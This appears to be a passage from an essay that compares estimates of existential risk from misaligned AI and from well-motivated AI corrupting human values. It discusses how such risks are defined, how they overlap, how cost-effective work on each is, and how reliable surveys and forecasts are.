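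Even that limit would be reached only if a catastrophe were certain. If the total risk from 100 equally likely problems is 20%, each has a probability of 0.2%.

In a related argument about AI risk in general, Christiano says that few problems can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because many such problems would leave almost no value. Twenty-two of them, each removing a tenth of what remained after the others, would leave about 10% of the value. Someone who hears of a new problem should therefore start out doubting that it is that large.

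Both arguments are reasonable starting points for someone without special knowledge of a problem, but they weaken when it is unclear where one problem ends and another begins. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019) lists about 30 sources of danger, some of which readers added later. Dai drew up the original list partly to emphasize that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, which seems to support Shah's argument. But the list comes with a warning that some entries are causes or subcategories of others. Kokotajlo, who took over maintaining the list, later suggested reorganizing it as a giant Venn diagram.

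Several of the entries could corrupt human values or make corrupted values permanent, including persuasive AI that ruins society's collective reasoning, technology that advances faster than wisdom, and people locking in their present idea of what is good too early. Suppose 30 equally likely sources share a total risk of 30%. Each then has a 1% chance of ruining the future and looks minor on its own. But if five of them are forms of value corruption, value corruption has a 5% chance of ruining the future. Listing bad goals as ten separate technical faults could make misalignment look small in the same way.

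Shah's definition also allows the risks to overlap. Suppose a mistaken argument spreads among the world's leaders, and they write it into a charter that nobody can change. If both the argument and the charter were necessary for the catastrophe, solving either problem would have prevented it. By Shah's test, the catastrophe counts in full toward the risk from each problem, so the probabilities could add up to more than 100%.

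### Catastrophes with more than one sufficient cause

Shah's last reason for a low number was the opposite case, in which either problem would have been enough by itself. He thought that if AI persuasion led to an existential catastrophe, it would probably be because society was terrible at coordinating, and such a society would have many other serious problems. Solving persuasion would then not save the future, because one of those other problems would ruin it.

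Suppose value corruption ruins 20% of all possible futures, but nine in ten of those would have failed anyway. Solving it would then save only 2% of all possible futures. Dai could correctly put the risk at 20% and Shah at 2% without disagreeing about any future event.

Part of the dispute may therefore be about definitions, but this can't easily explain all of it. Suppose misalignment and value corruption each ruin 20% of futures, and solving misalignment would save half of the futures it ruins, or 10% of all futures. This matches the figure Shah accepted for misalignment. His figure for value corruption was 0.1%, which would mean that solving it saves only one in 200 of the futures it ruins, and that the other 199 all fail for some other reason. Shah must also have thought that value corruption was much less likely to arise or to be disastrous, as his first two reasons suggest.

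He argued for treating misalignment differently because he saw it more as a direct technical challenge. A catastrophe caused by misalignment would therefore be weaker evidence that society was coordinating badly, and if engineers solved the problem, the rest of the world might be in good enough shape to survive. The difference seems smaller now that much of the worry about misalignment concerns companies racing one another, since a society that can't slow a race is also bad at coordinating.

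Counting only what a single solution would save can also hide a large danger. In the example, 18% of futures have value corruption and at least one other fatal problem. Solving value corruption alone would save none of these, and neither would solving only the other problems. Under Shah's test, they count toward none of the problems on the list, even though they all end in ruin. If people solved the other problems, value corruption would be the only fatal problem left in those futures, and solving it would then save the full 20%. The importance of value corruption therefore depends on how much progress people make on the other problems.

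### The size of a risk and the value of working on it

Dai and the people he argued with sometimes misunderstood each other because one was discussing the size of a problem and the other the usefulness of working on it. In 2018, Christiano rated work on value drift as perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment, and Dai took this to mean that drift would reduce the future's value by only 2%. He asked how this fitted with Christiano's view that most people don't care about preventing drift. Christiano replied that the factor of ten was "for cost-effectiveness, not for total value at risk". People's indifference makes research on drift less useful, but it doesn't reduce the value at risk.

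The same confusion arose in 2021. Shah said the problems Dai had raised were less important than alignment, and Dai asked whether he meant that they would destroy less value. Shah meant that extra effort on them would do less good. He disliked the phrase "expected value lost" because people with different goals will inevitably fail to get exactly the future they want, and he thought it odd to call something unavoidable a loss.

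His calculation treats the likelihood of each problem separately from the value of working on it. He thought misalignment was 100 times as likely to be an existential problem. He also thought a piece of alignment work was ten times as likely to address the right problem, because so little was known about what persuasive AI would look like or when it would arrive. But alignment work was also ten times as hard to produce. The two factors of ten cancel, leaving alignment work about 100 times as valuable. If the factor of 100 is replaced with Dai's estimate of between 1 and 5, and nothing else changes, alignment work is only 1 to 5 times as valuable.

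Christiano's chain similarly mixes the questions. Its later steps, about whether a better understanding is possible and whether people would use it, concern the usefulness of research. With one generation of drift and 50% for each unstated step, the average loss was about 6%. If there is also a 50% chance that research finds a good way to prevent drift in time, and a 50% chance that people adopt it, research would reduce that loss by only about 1.6 percentage points. Both numbers describe the same danger, but the second is a reduction in loss, so it isn't comparable with the 20% loss from misalignment.

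The value of an extra researcher also depends on how many people already work on the problem. Suppose that, for either risk, each doubling of the number of researchers removes the same fraction of the initial risk. The benefit of one more researcher is then roughly proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number already working on it. If 20 people worked on motivation and one on value corruption, an extra person would do about twice as much good on value corruption, even if that risk were ten times smaller. Christiano called motivation more urgent but said this was compatible with the next person doing more good on value drift.

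He also thought that, for the same amount of risk, problems that are easier to make progress on might deserve 2 to 10 times as many resources. It is hard to judge how easy it would be to make progress on value corruption. One reader of his 2023 estimates suggested that preventing people from going crazy could be an excellent opportunity because it was so neglected. Another replied that the problem was probably much harder to influence than takeover. It would happen later, when people had a huge amount of superhuman AI labor to apply to it, so researchers' work now might make little difference by comparison.

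That reply assumes the AI labor would be good at philosophy, which Dai doubted. If he was right, the labor would arrive too late or be of the wrong kind, and early work would be worth more. Someone optimistic about AI's philosophical ability should therefore think both that the risk is smaller and that there is less for people to do about it now.

### What surveys have asked

The estimates so far come from a handful of people who know one another's arguments. Surveys reach many more people, but they haven't included Dai's question.

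In a survey published in 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a single superintelligent system, AI systems that seek influence, war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. In the scenario closest to value corruption, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure and people gradually lose their influence over the future. Respondents disagreed a great deal, and no scenario stood out as the main danger.

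This survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before chatbots were in wide use. Its closest scenario also differs from Dai's, because people could lose influence without any change in their values.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Many were also worried about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. But respondents rated how much concern this deserved, and those ratings can't be turned into a probability. The question also didn't distinguish manipulation from the side effects of sincere help.

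No one seems to have surveyed people on how the existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values compares with the risk from badly motivated AI. A good survey would have to define corruption, since Shah's answer to a related question ranged from about 0% to above 90% depending on the definition. It would also need separate questions about how many futures value corruption would ruin and how many of those would be saved if people solved it.

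### How reliable the forecasts are

Answers to such questions can change with the wording. AI Impacts asked some of its respondents about a catastrophe caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. A different group, asked about AI causing a catastrophe in any way, gave a median of 5%, even though the broader risk must be at least as likely. Both groups were large random samples of the respondents, so the wording probably explains much of the difference. If wording can double an estimate, a twofold difference between two risks means very little, though a hundredfold difference is harder to explain this way.

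Christiano said his 2023 numbers should be read as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 33% one day and 66% the next without having learned anything new. Only one of them, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, was related to his regular work. He advised people not to defer to it, and still less to the others, including the other 15%, which covers outcomes such as humans driving themselves crazy.

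Before working out his ratio, Shah said that if the calculation favored work on persuasion over work on alignment, he would probably distrust the numbers instead of changing his mind. His figures therefore describe a view he already held and add little independent evidence for it. The same is probably true of Dai's figures, since he stated them without any calculation.

Carlsmith had two general doubts about his estimate that also apply here. His argument described a very specific future, and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong. He also pointed out that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it. Dai, Christiano and Shah were likewise discussing these risks in a community that takes them unusually seriously, so their agreement that both problems are real is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

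Research on long-range forecasting gives little reason to trust one side over the other. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts debated existential risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The institute later checked the short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to how worried people were about the long term.

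Forecasts about AI with bad goals may be tested one day, because any survivors would know if AI systems had disempowered humanity. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 for his forecast partly because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. A forecast of value corruption may never be tested, because the people checking it would judge by their changed values.
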